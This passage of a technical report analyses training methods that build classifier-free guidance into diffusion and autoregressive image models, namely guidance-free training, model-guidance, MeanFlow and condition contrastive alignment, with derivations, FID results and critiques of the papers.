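1. Draw a real image $x$ with its condition $c$, Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and values of $t$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Mix image and noise into $x_t$.
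2. In 10% of cases, replace $c$ with the null token.
3. Run the network on $x_t$ with this condition and $\beta$. The output is $\epsilon^{s}$.
4. Run the same network on $x_t$ with the null token and $\beta = 1$, without storing anything for the backward pass. The output is $\epsilon^{u}$.
5. Form the mixture $\beta\epsilon^{s} + (1-\beta)\epsilon^{u}$ and take its squared difference from $\epsilon$.
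6. Update the weights, treating $\epsilon^{u}$ as a constant.

To generate an image, the user picks a value of $\beta$ and runs the network once per sampling step. Training differs from CFG training only in the input $\beta$ and the extra pass in step 4. The network encodes $\beta$ as a Fourier embedding, passes it through a few layers, and combines it with the time or class embedding.

Chen and colleagues start fine-tuning with the last of these layers set to zero, so $\beta$ has no effect at first and the network returns $\epsilon^{c}$ at every scale. The mixture is then too close to the unconditional prediction $\epsilon^{u}$, by $(1-\beta)(\epsilon^{c}-\epsilon^{u})$. Minimizing the loss corrects this by moving the network's output away from $\epsilon^{u}$, as guidance does.

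Besides teaching the unconditional prediction, step 2 has a second purpose (this argument is original). Under the loss as first written, a network of unlimited capacity could combine any wrong $\epsilon^{u}$ with an $\epsilon^{s}$ that compensates for it, and the mixture would still fit perfectly at every $\beta$ above zero. Examples with the null token prevent this by making the network fit the unconditional data, and the stop-gradient blocks gradients from labelled examples through $\epsilon^{u}$. The Stable Diffusion fine-tuning run was an exception because it dropped no prompts. The model's unconditional prediction came from pretraining alone, and nothing in the loss kept it correct while the shared weights changed.

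Because $\beta$ is drawn uniformly, the probability that the guidance scale $s$ exceeds a value $S$ is $1/(1+S)$, so half the examples have $s$ above 1 and a tenth have $s$ above 9.

### What a perfect network learns

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity and data, the trained network satisfies

$$\epsilon^{s}(x_t, c, \beta) = -\sigma_t\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\right]$$

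The proof takes two steps. On null-token examples, the loss is the ordinary unconditional loss times a constant, so $\epsilon^{u}$ converges to the unconditional prediction. On labelled examples, the squared error is smallest when the mixture equals the conditional prediction, and solving for $\epsilon^{s}$ gives the formula. Since $1/\beta = 1+s$, this is the CFG rule with exact scores.

The match holds at every noise level, so a sampler that uses the network produces the guided output. The theorem doesn't establish that the result is the tilted target, although Chen and colleagues describe it that way. The reason is the same one that makes CFG miss that target. *SCALE* (Hur, Lee et al., 2026) illustrates this with points from three classes arranged in a spiral. At a guidance scale of 5, samples from both GFT and a distilled model drifted away from the class boundaries, and some fell outside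 the data altogether.

Rewriting the loss shows how close GFT is to distillation (another original derivation). Taking $\beta$ out of the squared error turns it into

$$\beta^2\,\Big\lVert \epsilon^{s} - \big[(1+s)\,\epsilon - s\,\epsilon^{u}\big] \Big\rVert^2$$

The term in square brackets is the guidance rule with the actual noise $\epsilon$ in place of the conditional prediction $\epsilon^{c}$. A distilled student's target uses a teacher's $\epsilon^{c}$ instead. The two targets agree on average, because $\epsilon^{c}$ is the average of $\epsilon$ over all the images that could have led to $x_t$. GFT's target varies between examples, with a spread proportional to $1+s$, and the factor $\beta^2$ stops this variation from dominating training at high guidance scales. GFT's target is noisier, but the network learns from real images and doesn't inherit a fixed teacher's mistakes.

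### The version for tokens

For an autoregressive model, the mixture applies to the logits:

$$\ell^{c} = \beta\,\ell^{s} + (1-\beta)\,\ell^{u}$$

Training passes $\ell^{c}$ through the softmax and minimises the negative log-probability of the correct token, again with a stop-gradient on $\ell^{u}$. In the earlier three-token example, the guided logits at $s=1$ are 3, 2 and −1, and the unconditional logits are 1, 2 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the mixture is their average, 2, 2 and 0, which matches the conditional logits. Sampling applies the softmax to $\ell^{s}$ at each position, so a perfect network reproduces token-wise CFG and differs from the tilted target in the same way.

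The same formula suits masked models, which predict hidden tokens from visible ones. However, Chen and colleagues tested only one masked model, MAR. It predicts its tokens with small diffusion heads and therefore uses the noise version, so they did not test the logit version on a masked model.

### Errors under strong guidance

GFT fits the mixture but samples from only one part of it, and this matters when $\beta$ is small (the analysis here is original). Suppose the mixture is off by $\delta$ and the unconditional prediction is exact. The sampled prediction is then off by

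$$\frac{\delta}{\beta} = (1+s)\,\delta$$

At $s=9$ the error grows tenfold. If the unconditional prediction also has an error, the total error has the form derived earlier for a guided teacher, with $\delta$ in place of the conditional network's error. GFT therefore isn't inherently less accurate than CFG. Their relative accuracy depends on whether a network that handles every $\beta$ fits the mixture as well as an ordinary network fits the conditional prediction, which is the same at all scales.

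The training loss is a poor measure of the sampled network's accuracy under strong guidance, where $\beta$ is small. Because of the factor $\beta^2$, an error in $\epsilon^{s}$ at $s=9$ adds only a hundredth as much to the loss as an error of the same size at $s=0$. Chen and colleagues report that the loss falls at least as fast under GFT as under CFG training, and they treat the two curves as comparable because both measure how well the conditional prediction fits. This supports their claim that training is stable, but it doesn't show that the sampled network is accurate at small $\beta$.

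Hur and colleagues use a related mixture in their own method and derive the same division by the mixing coefficient. They keep their coefficient above 0.5 for class-conditional models and above 0.25 for text-to-image models, which limits error growth to factors of two and four, respectively, though their stated reason is to concentrate training on useful strengths. In the GFT experiments with MAR, Chen and colleagues also found that the $\beta$ input might not capture the effect of the guidance scale precisely, so they tuned a schedule that changes $\beta$ during sampling.

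### Fine-tuning existing models

Chen and colleagues converted five pretrained models, each with less than 5% of its original training compute. VAR is an autoregressive model that builds an image at increasing resolutions. The table lists FID on ImageNet at 256×256 for every model except Stable Diffusion, for which it lists FID on COCO prompts.

| Model | No guidance | CFG | GFT, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
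| DiT-XL/2 | 9.34 | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| VAR-d30 | 5.26 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| LlamaGen-3B | 9.44 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| MAR-B | 4.17 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.10 |

The results for VAR and LlamaGen are ties, because differences of 0.01 are too small to be meaningful. When Hur and colleagues reevaluated the guided DiT with the same sampler and number of steps, they got 2.17 instead of 2.11. MAR keeps 94% of the improvement from guidance, and Stable Diffusion keeps 98%, about the same as with distillation.

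DiT is the only model on which GFT noticeably improves on CFG. Loss of variety doesn't seem to explain the gain, because Hur and colleagues report a recall of 0.60 for both methods, with a precision of 0.81 for GFT and 0.80 for CFG. GFT continued to train on real images, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. The distilled student trained for the same number of epochs and stayed at 2.11, but it was copying a fixed teacher. A better control would continue ordinary training for the same 28 epochs and then apply CFG.

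Most of the improvement came in the first epoch, when DiT's FID without guidance fell from 9.34 to 2.22. It reached 2.05 after three epochs. The first epoch uses about 1.3 million images, with roughly four network evaluations each. Sampling without guidance saves one evaluation per step, so with 50 steps, the evaluations saved match those used in the first epoch after about 100,000 generated images, and those used in all 28 epochs after about 2.9 million (both figures are this report's own estimates).

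### Training from scratch

The more distinctive use of GFT is to train a new model without first training a CFG version. Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on smaller models because they had limited compute. They trained each GFT model for as many epochs as its baseline, between 80 and 800 depending on the architecture.

| Model | Measure | CFG | GFT, fine-tuned | GFT, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
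| DiT-B/2 | FID | 9.72 | 10.9 | 9.04 |
| | IS | 161.5 | 128.5 | 166.6 |
| MAR-B | FID | 2.27 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| | IS | 260.7 | 264.7 | 279.5 |
| LlamaGen-L | FID | 3.06 | 2.88 | 2.52 |
| | IS | 257.1 | 238.4 | 270.5 |
| VAR-d16 | FID | 3.36 | 3.28 | 3.42 |
| | IS | 280.1 | 251.3 | 254.8 |

When trained from scratch, GFT has a better FID than CFG on DiT-B/2 and LlamaGen-L and the same FID on MAR-B. It does worse on VAR-d16, where the FID differs only slightly but the IS is 25 points lower. The fine-tuned VAR-d16 also has a much lower IS than CFG. Guidance that is slightly too weak would produce this pattern, though the scores alone can't confirm that explanation. Chen and colleagues say that models trained from scratch outperform fine-tuned ones, which holds for three of the four architectures.

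VAR also required a change to the method. Its standard sampler doesn't use a constant guidance scale. At step $n$ of $N$, counting from zero, the scale is $s_0\,n/(N-1)$, so guidance starts at zero and grows. Chen and colleagues found this schedule crucial for good results and built a similar one into training:

$$s_n = s_0\left(\frac{n}{N-1}\right)^{1.5}$$

The exponent of 1.5 did slightly better than 1, the value that would copy the sampler. GFT can therefore reproduce a varying scale, but the developer has to choose its shape before training.

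The extra pass may slow training less than the 19% per update that Chen and colleagues measured on DiT-XL/2. Hur and colleagues measured 6% on the smaller DiT-B/2 with consumer graphics cards. DiT-B/2 trains on about 102 million noisy images, so GFT adds that many model evaluations. A 50-step sampler saves as many after generating about two million images. Fine-tuning takes less compute if a suitable CFG model already exists, but for DiT-B/2 it gave a worse FID than CFG.

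### Adjusting the guidance scale

A single FID measures a model only at its best setting. To test the whole range, Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$ and plotted FID against IS for the class-conditional models, precision against recall for DiT and LlamaGen, and FID against CLIP score for Stable Diffusion. They describe the GFT curves as comparable to those of CFG. The curves show that a user can still trade variety for fidelity, but not that a given $\beta$ has the same effect as the corresponding $s$, because two models could follow the same curve and reach different points on it at the same nominal scale.

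Hur and colleagues compared GFT and distillation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at one strong guidance scale, 7.5, which is the usual default. This corresponds to $s=6.5$ if 1 on their scale means no guidance, but to $s=7.5$ by the formula they print. GFT had a better FID than distillation (12.50 against 15.12) and a better CLIP score (0.321 against 0.314). Distillation did slightly better on all four automatic predictors of human ratings, including ImageReward (0.06 against 0.02). Both methods improved greatly on the unguided model, which had an FID of 22.47 and an ImageReward of −1.30. The comparison doesn't include CFG itself, so we can't tell from it which method follows the guided sampler more closely.

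### Later uses of the method

Hur and colleagues also tested whether GFT simplifies further training. They tuned the Stable Diffusion version with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. They kept $\beta$ at 1 during tuning and lowered it only for sampling, much as developers tune a language model at its normal temperature. The resulting model still needs only one pass per step and lets the user choose a guidance scale. Without guidance, DPO barely improved Stable Diffusion.

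*Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses GFT's mixture of conditional and unconditional predictions to build guidance into a different kind of training, with one fixed scale per model. The training compares images through the features of pretrained vision networks, and fine-tunes the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to work in four to eight steps.

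| s | CLIP, CFG at sampling | CLIP, GFT mixture | HPS, CFG at sampling | HPS, GFT mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.85 | 31.17 | 9.27 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 32.16 | 31.57 | 9.70 | 9.78 |

Without guidance, the scores were 30.38 for CLIP and 7.41 for HPS, so at $s=1$ the mixture kept all of the HPS gain but only about two thirds of the CLIP gain. These models trained for only 500 steps, and longer training might close the gap. The theorem also no longer applies, because it relies on the squared error being smallest at the average prediction, and a loss on image features generally has its minimum elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also tried moving the guidance from the prediction to the training target, which gave lower scores at every scale they tested. They extended their few-step method to video and image editing, but trained those models without the mixture.

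*iWAM* (2026) applies GFT to a world model, a network that learns how a scene develops, and uses it to predict actions. Its loss has the same form, with velocities in place of noise and the guidance scale as an input. One-pass guidance also gives the network internal activations that correspond to the guided prediction, which *iWAM* uses. CFG has no such activations because it combines two outputs outside the network.

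Work on audio has instead put guidance into the training target. *MeanAudio* (2025) does this for text-to-audio generation. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts model-guidance (MG) to the speech synthesiser F5-TTS. With 32 sampling steps, a speech recogniser's word error rate was 1.96% on speech from the adapted model, which runs one pass per step, and 2.28% on speech from the original model with CFG.

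## What happens when a model supplies its own guidance target?

GFT's target contains the network's unconditional prediction, which guidance does not change. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (February 2025) proposed model-guidance (MG), which also puts the conditional prediction into the target. Training changes this prediction, so as it becomes more strongly guided, the target does too. Whether this process converges depends on the guidance weight and on exactly which prediction goes into the target.

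### One training update

MG starts from ordinary diffusion training, with the null token replacing the condition in about 10% of examples. The program runs the network on each noisy image with and without the condition and adds the weighted difference to the true noise $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta^{c} - \epsilon_\theta^{u}\big)$$

The loss is the squared difference between the network's conditional prediction and $\epsilon'$, with a stop-gradient on the added term. If the condition is the null token, the two predictions are identical and the target is the noise, so the network still learns the unconditional prediction. To generate an image, the sampler computes the conditional prediction once per step.

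The paper's loss computes the added term with a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of recent weights and therefore change slowly. The pseudocode uses the current network instead. Both versions have the same final solution because the copy and the network match once training has settled. The copy requires two extra forward passes per update, while the current network requires only one because it has already made the conditional prediction.

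### Where training settles

Suppose the unconditional prediction is correct. For a given noisy image and condition, the true noise averages to the exact conditional prediction $\epsilon^{c}$. The network stops changing when its own prediction equals the average target:

$$\epsilon_\theta^{c} = \epsilon^{c} + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta^{c} - \epsilon^{u}\big)$$

Solving for $\epsilon_\theta^{c}$ gives

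$$\epsilon_\theta^{c} = \epsilon^{c} + \frac{w}{1-w}\,\big(\epsilon^{c} - \epsilon^{u}\big)$$

This is CFG with scale $s = w/(1-w)$. The derivation is this report's own, but *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) gives a CFG scale of $1/(1-w)$ for $w$ between 0 and 1, which is equivalent if a scale of 1 means no guidance. However, the CFG formula just before that result in the paper uses the convention that a scale of 0 means no guidance, so the scale should be $w/(1-w)$ there.

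| w | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective scale s | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | none |

The scale exceeds $w$ because the averaged copy that supplies the target acquires guidance too. If training proceeded in rounds, with the network fitting its target completely before the copy caught up, the scale would be $w$ after the first round, $w + w^2$ after the second, and $w + w^2 + w^3$ after the third. At $w=0.5$ the scale is 0.875 after three rounds and approaches 1. At $w=0.9$ it is only 5.9 after ten rounds, still far from its limit of 9. At $w=1$ each round adds 1, so the scale grows without limit. When $w$ is above 1, the equation again has a solution, with a negative scale, but training moves away from it.

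In the Gaussian example, $s=2$ corresponds to $w=2/3$. At noise variance 1, the conditional, unconditional and guided scores are $-0.5x$, $-0.33x$ and $-0.83x$. The guided score minus the unconditional score is $-0.5x$, and adding two thirds of this to the conditional score gives the guided score again.

*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* presents $w$ as the exponent in $p(x_t \mid c)\,p(c \mid x_t)^w$, which would make $w$ equal to $s$. But the classifier implied by the network becomes sharper as the network learns guidance, so $w$ and $s$ differ. The paper also criticises CFG because CFG's combined densities at different noise levels don't come from adding noise to one distribution. MG has the same problem because it combines the same densities at every noise level. A perfect MG model therefore gives the guided output and, like CFG, misses the tilted target.

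### How close MG is to GFT

GFT's pseudo-temperature is $\beta = 1/(1+s)$, which for MG equals $1-w$. The two methods turn out to be even closer than this suggests (the comparison is original). If the current network supplies the target, the difference between MG's prediction and its target is

$$\epsilon_\theta^{c} - \epsilon' = (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta^{c} + w\,\epsilon_\theta^{u} - \epsilon$$

With $\beta = 1-w$, this is the error in GFT's mixture. Both methods treat $\epsilon_\theta^{u}$ as a constant, so on labelled examples they change the weights in the same direction. GFT's update is $\beta$ times as large, because its loss multiplies the network's output by $\beta$.

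At a single fixed scale, MG is therefore GFT with more weight on the labelled examples relative to the null-token ones. The averaged copy also affects training, but not the solution. Published results for the two methods can still differ because of training length, sampler or the range of scales, and such differences are weak evidence about the objectives themselves.

### Which prediction supplies the target?

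A network trained at one value of $w$ has one built-in guidance scale. To make the scale adjustable, MG can give the network $w$ as an input and draw a new value for each training example. The network then has a different conditional prediction for every $w$, and the effective scale depends on which one is used in the target (also an original calculation).

| Input that supplies the conditional prediction | Effective scale | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.9 |
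|---|---|---|---|
| The same w | w/(1 − w) | 1 | 9 |
| 0, trained without guidance | w | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1, as the paper prints it | none | none | none |

The printed formula takes the conditional prediction at input 1 and the unconditional one at input 0. At $w=1$, the training target would be the network's own prediction plus a constant offset, so its guidance would grow without limit. Predictions at every other input would drift too, because their targets also use the prediction at input 1. The paper's scale-aware models clearly didn't behave this way, so their training must have differed from the formula or avoided $w=1$.

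The paper also uses two inconsistent scales for $w$, which may explain the first inconsistency. In the text, the ordinary model is $w=0$, consistent with the loss, and the automatic adjustment starts there. In the results, the ordinary model is $w=1$, and MG is tested from 1.25 to 2. If 1 means no guidance, taking the conditional prediction at input 1 makes sense, but the multiplier in the target should then be $w-1$.

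The results suggest that the label is $1+s$. For DiT-B/2, a smaller version of DiT, FID was 9.86 at a label of 1.25, 7.24 at 1.5, 8.21 at 1.75 and 9.66 at 2, while IS rose from 176 to 225. If the label were instead $1+w$, the model labelled 2 would have been trained with $w=1$, where the self-referential loss has no stable solution, but its scores show no such breakdown. Anyone implementing MG should therefore check the effective scale directly, for instance by comparing $\epsilon_\theta^{c}$ with the guided predictions of an ordinary model.

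### Doing without the null token or a fixed weight

MG's other variants remove the null token or choose the weight automatically. The following FIDs are for small models trained for 400,000 updates in batches of 256 images. SiT has the same architecture as DiT but, like FLUX, learns velocities.

| Variant | DiT-B/2 | SiT-B/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| MG, best fixed weight | 7.24 | 6.49 |
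| MG, automatic weight | 7.60 | 6.86 |
| MG, weight as an input | 8.13 | 7.33 |
| MG, no null token | 9.66 | 9.03 |

Without a null token, MG estimates the unconditional prediction by averaging the network's conditional predictions for $N$ labels. The paper justifies this by the law of total probability, but that law requires different weights:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \sum_i p_t(c_i \mid x_t)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c_i)$$

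Labels that fit the noisy image should count more, while MG counts them all equally. Equal weights are right only if the image fits every class equally well, as it does near pure noise. The paper blames the worse FID on a poor estimate and suggests a larger batch, but averaging over more labels wouldn't correct the weights. (With the right weights, the guidance in the individual predictions would cancel, and the average would be the plain unconditional prediction.)

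The automatic variant starts without guidance and adjusts the weight based on evaluations during training. It comes within 0.4 FID of the best manually chosen weight. According to the paper, it raises the weight when quality falls and lowers it otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would add guidance even when too much guidance had caused the drop in quality, so the implementation probably needs another safeguard.

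MG is also sensitive to how often training drops the label. For DiT-B/2, FID was 7.24 at a drop rate of 10% and 7.62 at 15%, but 11.7 at 5%. The fixed point depends on a correct unconditional prediction, and any error in that prediction is multiplied by $s$ in the sampled prediction. Training on too few null-token examples may therefore harm MG more than it harms an unguided model.

### The ImageNet results

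The main comparison uses the largest versions of both models on ImageNet at 256×256.

| Model | Method | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | No guidance | 9.62 | 121.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT-XL/2 | CFG | 2.27 | 278.2 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DiT-XL/2 | MG | 2.03 | 292.1 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| SiT-XL/2 | No guidance | 8.61 | 131.7 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SiT-XL/2 | CFG | 2.06 | 277.5 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
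| SiT-XL/2 | MG | 1.34 | 321.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

MG has a better FID than CFG on both models and keeps almost all of the unguided model's recall. At 512×512, FID improves less, from 3.04 to 2.78 on DiT and from 2.62 to 2.24 on SiT.

In the DiT comparison, MG used 1,000 sampling steps, while the guided baseline used 250 steps with two evaluations each, according to *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (Geng, Deng and colleagues, 2025). MG thus needed twice as many evaluations per image, even though the MG paper lists it as twice as fast. Chen and colleagues measured 2.11 for the same guided DiT with another sampler, so evaluation settings alone could account for much of MG's 0.24 lead. On SiT, both methods used 250 steps, and the 0.72 gap is too large to dismiss this way.

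A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't state how long the two headline models trained. After 400,000 updates, MG had an FID of 3.37 on DiT-XL/2 and 2.89 on SiT-XL/2, so the headline models must have trained for longer or started from existing weights. The baselines are published numbers for finished models. A fair test would train the same network for just as long with the ordinary loss, apply CFG at its best scale, and use the same sampler.

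The claim that MG speeds up training by at least 6.5 times has a similar weakness. The claim is based on comparing MG's FID during training with that of unguided DiT and SiT. Guidance improves FID without any training, so most of MG's lead could be the ordinary benefit of guidance.

If MG settled exactly at its fixed point, it would have the same recall as CFG at the same effective scale. A lower effective scale would explain the higher recall, but not the higher IS. The improvement must therefore come from something the fixed-point analysis doesn't cover, such as different training or smaller network errors.

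The paper also compares the methods on points in the plane that form a grid divided between two classes. CFG produced fewer outliers than the conditional model, but its samples clustered in the centre of each region. MG also produced fewer outliers and covered the regions better. CFG's sampling paths turned sharply near the beginning, while MG's led more directly to the data. The comparisons are visual, and the caption gives no guidance scales. Exact versions of the two methods would follow identical paths at the same effective scale, so the figure can't show that MG has a better target.

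A user can still apply CFG to an MG model, but this requires a second evaluation. Because the null-token prediction contains no guidance, applying CFG with scale $s'$ to a model trained with scale $s$ gives a total scale of $(1+s)(1+s')-1$ (an original calculation). For example, an MG model with $s=1$ sampled with $s'=1$ behaves like an ordinary model at $s=3$.

### Guidance inside a one-step model

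Including guidance in the training target is particularly useful for one-step generators, because a second evaluation would double their computation at inference and they have no later steps to correct an error. MeanFlow, by Geng, Deng and colleagues, trains such a generator from scratch, without a teacher.

A flow model mixes image and noise as $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$ and learns the velocity $v$, the average of $\epsilon - x$ over the pairs that could have produced $x_t$. A sampler follows this velocity in many small steps. MeanFlow instead learns the average velocity between two times $r$ and $t$ on the sampling path:

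$$\bar v(x_t, r, t) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(x_\tau, \tau)\,d\tau$$

A network that knows $\bar v$ can jump from pure noise $x_1$ to an image in one evaluation, as $x_0 = x_1 - \bar v(x_1, 0, 1)$. Calculating the integral for every training example would be too expensive. Multiplying both sides by $t-r$ and differentiating with respect to $t$ removes it:

$$\bar v(x_t, r, t) = v(x_t, t) - (t-r)\,\frac{d}{dt}\bar v(x_t, r, t)$$

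MeanFlow uses the right-hand side as its training target, with $\epsilon - x$ in place of $v$ and the network's derivative in the last term, so the target depends on the network even without guidance. A stop-gradient keeps the update simple. Computing the derivative added 16% to the training time in a benchmark.

To include guidance, MeanFlow replaces the velocity in this target with

$$\tilde v = a\,(\epsilon - x) + \kappa\,v_\theta^{c} + (1 - a - \kappa)\,v_\theta^{u}$$

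where $a$ and $\kappa$ are fixed before training, and $v_\theta^{c}$ and $v_\theta^{u}$ are the network's predictions at $r=t$. Geng, Deng and colleagues give the effective scale as $a/(1-\kappa)$, with 1 for no guidance, so

$$s = \frac{a}{1-\kappa} - 1$$

Setting $a=1$ gives MG's target, with $w=\kappa$, and the same fixed point. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives $(1+s)(\epsilon - x) - s\,v_\theta^{u}$, which is GFT's target written in terms of velocities.

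With the effective scale held at $s=1$, a small model's one-step FID was 20.15 at $\kappa=0$, 19.15 at 0.5, 18.63 at 0.9 and 19.17 at 0.95. Reduced noise in the target may explain the improvement (this explanation is original to this report). The random part of $\tilde v$ is $a(\epsilon - x)$, and raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers $a$ from 2 to 0.2. At $r=t$ this only makes the update smaller, as in the comparison of MG with GFT. Over longer intervals, the network learns an average velocity from a target that contains its separate, less noisy prediction of the current velocity. *SoFlow* (2025), another one-step method, also reports that guidance makes its target more variable, and it mixes in the model's own prediction to counter this.

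The same small model, trained for 80 epochs at one scale at a time with $\kappa=0$, shows how much guidance matters:

| s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FID | 61.06 | 33.33 | 20.15 | 15.53 | 20.75 |

The largest MeanFlow model, with $s=1.5$, reached an FID of 3.43 with one evaluation. A version with $s=1$, trained for longer and sampled with two evaluations, reached 2.20, close to the guided DiT's 2.27 with 500 evaluations. Both MeanFlow models applied guidance only over part of the noise range.

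MeanFlow also avoids the error caused by applying guidance to an already trained one-step model, because it guides the velocity at each noise level before averaging. A perfect MeanFlow model would therefore reach the same endpoint as the many-step deterministic CFG sampler. In the Gaussian example at $s=1$, that gives a variance of 0.50, whereas guiding two one-step predictions gave 0.34.

### Making the built-in scale adjustable

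The original MeanFlow has to fix its scale before training, when the best value isn't yet known. Geng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Mean Flows*, found that the best scale falls as a model trains for longer or takes more sampling steps. Their version gives the network the scale as an input. Writing the scale as $1+s$, their target velocity is

$$(\epsilon - x) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{1+s}\Big)\big(v_\theta^{c} - v_\theta^{u}\big)$$

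The network makes both predictions at the scale the example is training. This is MG with $w = s/(1+s)$, and its fixed point has exactly the scale the user requests. Because $1+s$ ranges from 1 to 8, $w$ never exceeds 0.875 and the target always has a stable solution. If the program took the conditional prediction at $s=0$ instead, a request for $s=7$ would give an effective scale of only 0.875.

The network also receives the start and end of the time interval in which guidance applies. During training, the program draws both at random and switches guidance off outside the interval. A user can then choose a scale and an interval and still generate an image in one evaluation.

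| MeanFlow-B/2, one evaluation | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 32.69 | 6.17 |
| Improved loss | 30.76 | 5.68 |
| Improved loss, scale as input | 25.15 | 5.52 |
| Improved loss, scale and interval as inputs | 20.95 | 4.57 |

The improved loss calculates the derivative along a predicted velocity instead of the noisier $\epsilon - x$. In the first two rows, the two columns are separately trained models, while each of the last two rows is one model at different settings. Making the guidance scale adjustable barely changed the guided FID because the original scale was close to the best for this model. Most of the later gain came from restricting guidance to an interval. With a new architecture and longer training, the largest model reached an FID of 1.72 with one evaluation and 1.54 with two.

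The unguided FID also fell by almost ten points when the scale and interval became inputs. Geng, Lu and colleagues suggest that training at many scales helps the network generalise. Alternatively, the network may not separate neighbouring scales perfectly, so that its output at $s=0$ contains a little guidance. In the earlier experiment, FID nearly halved between $s=0$ and $s=0.5$, so even a little guidance could have a visible effect. Comparing the predictions at $s=0$ with those of an unguided model would help to decide between the two explanations.

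### Later variants

Other methods now use both MG and MeanFlow's guidance. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* uses MG to train its ImageNet models, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) adopts the scale and interval inputs of improved MeanFlow. *Co-Evolving Paths and Flows via Path-Flow Alignment* (2026) starts from converged SiT models trained with MG and also learns the path between noise and image. For both the small and the largest SiT, this gave a better FID than continuing to train with MG alone.

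The self-supplied offset can compare a stronger model's predictions with a weaker model's, as in autoguidance, instead of comparing predictions with and without a label. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak to Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) builds this contrast into SiT's training objective to improve the unguided model, so that it relies less on guidance during sampling.

For one-step video generation, *Guidance Is a Field, Not a Scalar* (2026) replaces the single guidance scale with guidance that varies over the noise interval the model jumps across. *MeanFlow Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) instead removes guidance altogether, because MeanFlow was highly sensitive to the guidance settings. It distils an unguided class-conditional teacher into a MeanFlow model in the same latent space, and reports a one-step FID of 3.23 on ImageNet at 512×512.

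## How does condition-contrastive alignment turn guidance into preference-style fine-tuning?

Distillation, GFT and MG all fit the network's prediction at a single noise level or token position, so an ideal version of each would reproduce the guided output, including its departures from the tilted target. Condition Contrastive Alignment (CCA) instead uses the likelihood of a whole image, and its ideal solution is the tilted target. Chen and colleagues published CCA in October 2024, shortly before GFT, which has the same first author.

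### Learning the likelihood ratio from shuffled labels

Taking the logarithm of the tilted target shows how far it lies from the ordinary conditional distribution:

$$\log \frac{p_s(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c)} = s \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} - \log Z(c)$$

No dataset follows $p_s$, but ordinary labelled images are enough to learn the likelihood ratio on the right. CCA learns it with noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that estimates the ratio between two densities by solving a classification problem.

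Imagine a classifier that receives an image and a label and has to decide whether they belong together. Half of its training examples are matched pairs from the dataset. The other half combine a real image with the label of some other image. If $r(x,c)$ is the classifier's output and $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ the probability it gives to a match, the usual classification loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,c)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,c)\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(c)} \log \sigma\big(-r(x,c)\big)$$

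A classifier of unlimited capacity can choose $r$ separately for each pair, so we can minimise the loss one pair at a time. A given pair turns up with density $p(x,c)$ among the matched examples and $p(x)p(c)$ among the shuffled ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$p(x,c)\,\big(1-\sigma(r)\big) = p(x)\,p(c)\,\sigma(r)$$

and therefore

$$e^{r} = \frac{\sigma(r)}{1-\sigma(r)} = \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

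The loss is convex in $r$, so this is the only minimum. The best classifier outputs the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Chen and colleagues call the conditional residual. They prove the same result by rewriting the loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a constant.

On ImageNet, shuffling gives an image its correct label about one time in 1,000. These accidental matches belong in the training data because they keep the likelihood ratio finite. A photograph whose class is unmistakable appears with its correct label 1,000 times as often among the matched pairs as among the shuffled ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1,000.

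### Building the classifier out of two generators

A classifier of this kind judges finished images, so it can't directly tell an autoregressive model which token to choose next. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by building the classifier out of the generator they want to train:

$$r_\theta(x,c) = b \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{s}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen pretrained model, and $p_\theta$ starts as a copy of it. A network that predicts tokens can compute both likelihoods exactly. If this classifier reaches its optimum, $r_\theta$ equals the log likelihood ratio, and solving for the generator gives

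$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c) \left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{1/b}$$

If the reference model is accurate, this is the tilted target at scale $s = 1/b$, without its normaliser. After training, the developer discards the reference model and samples from $p_\theta$ as usual.

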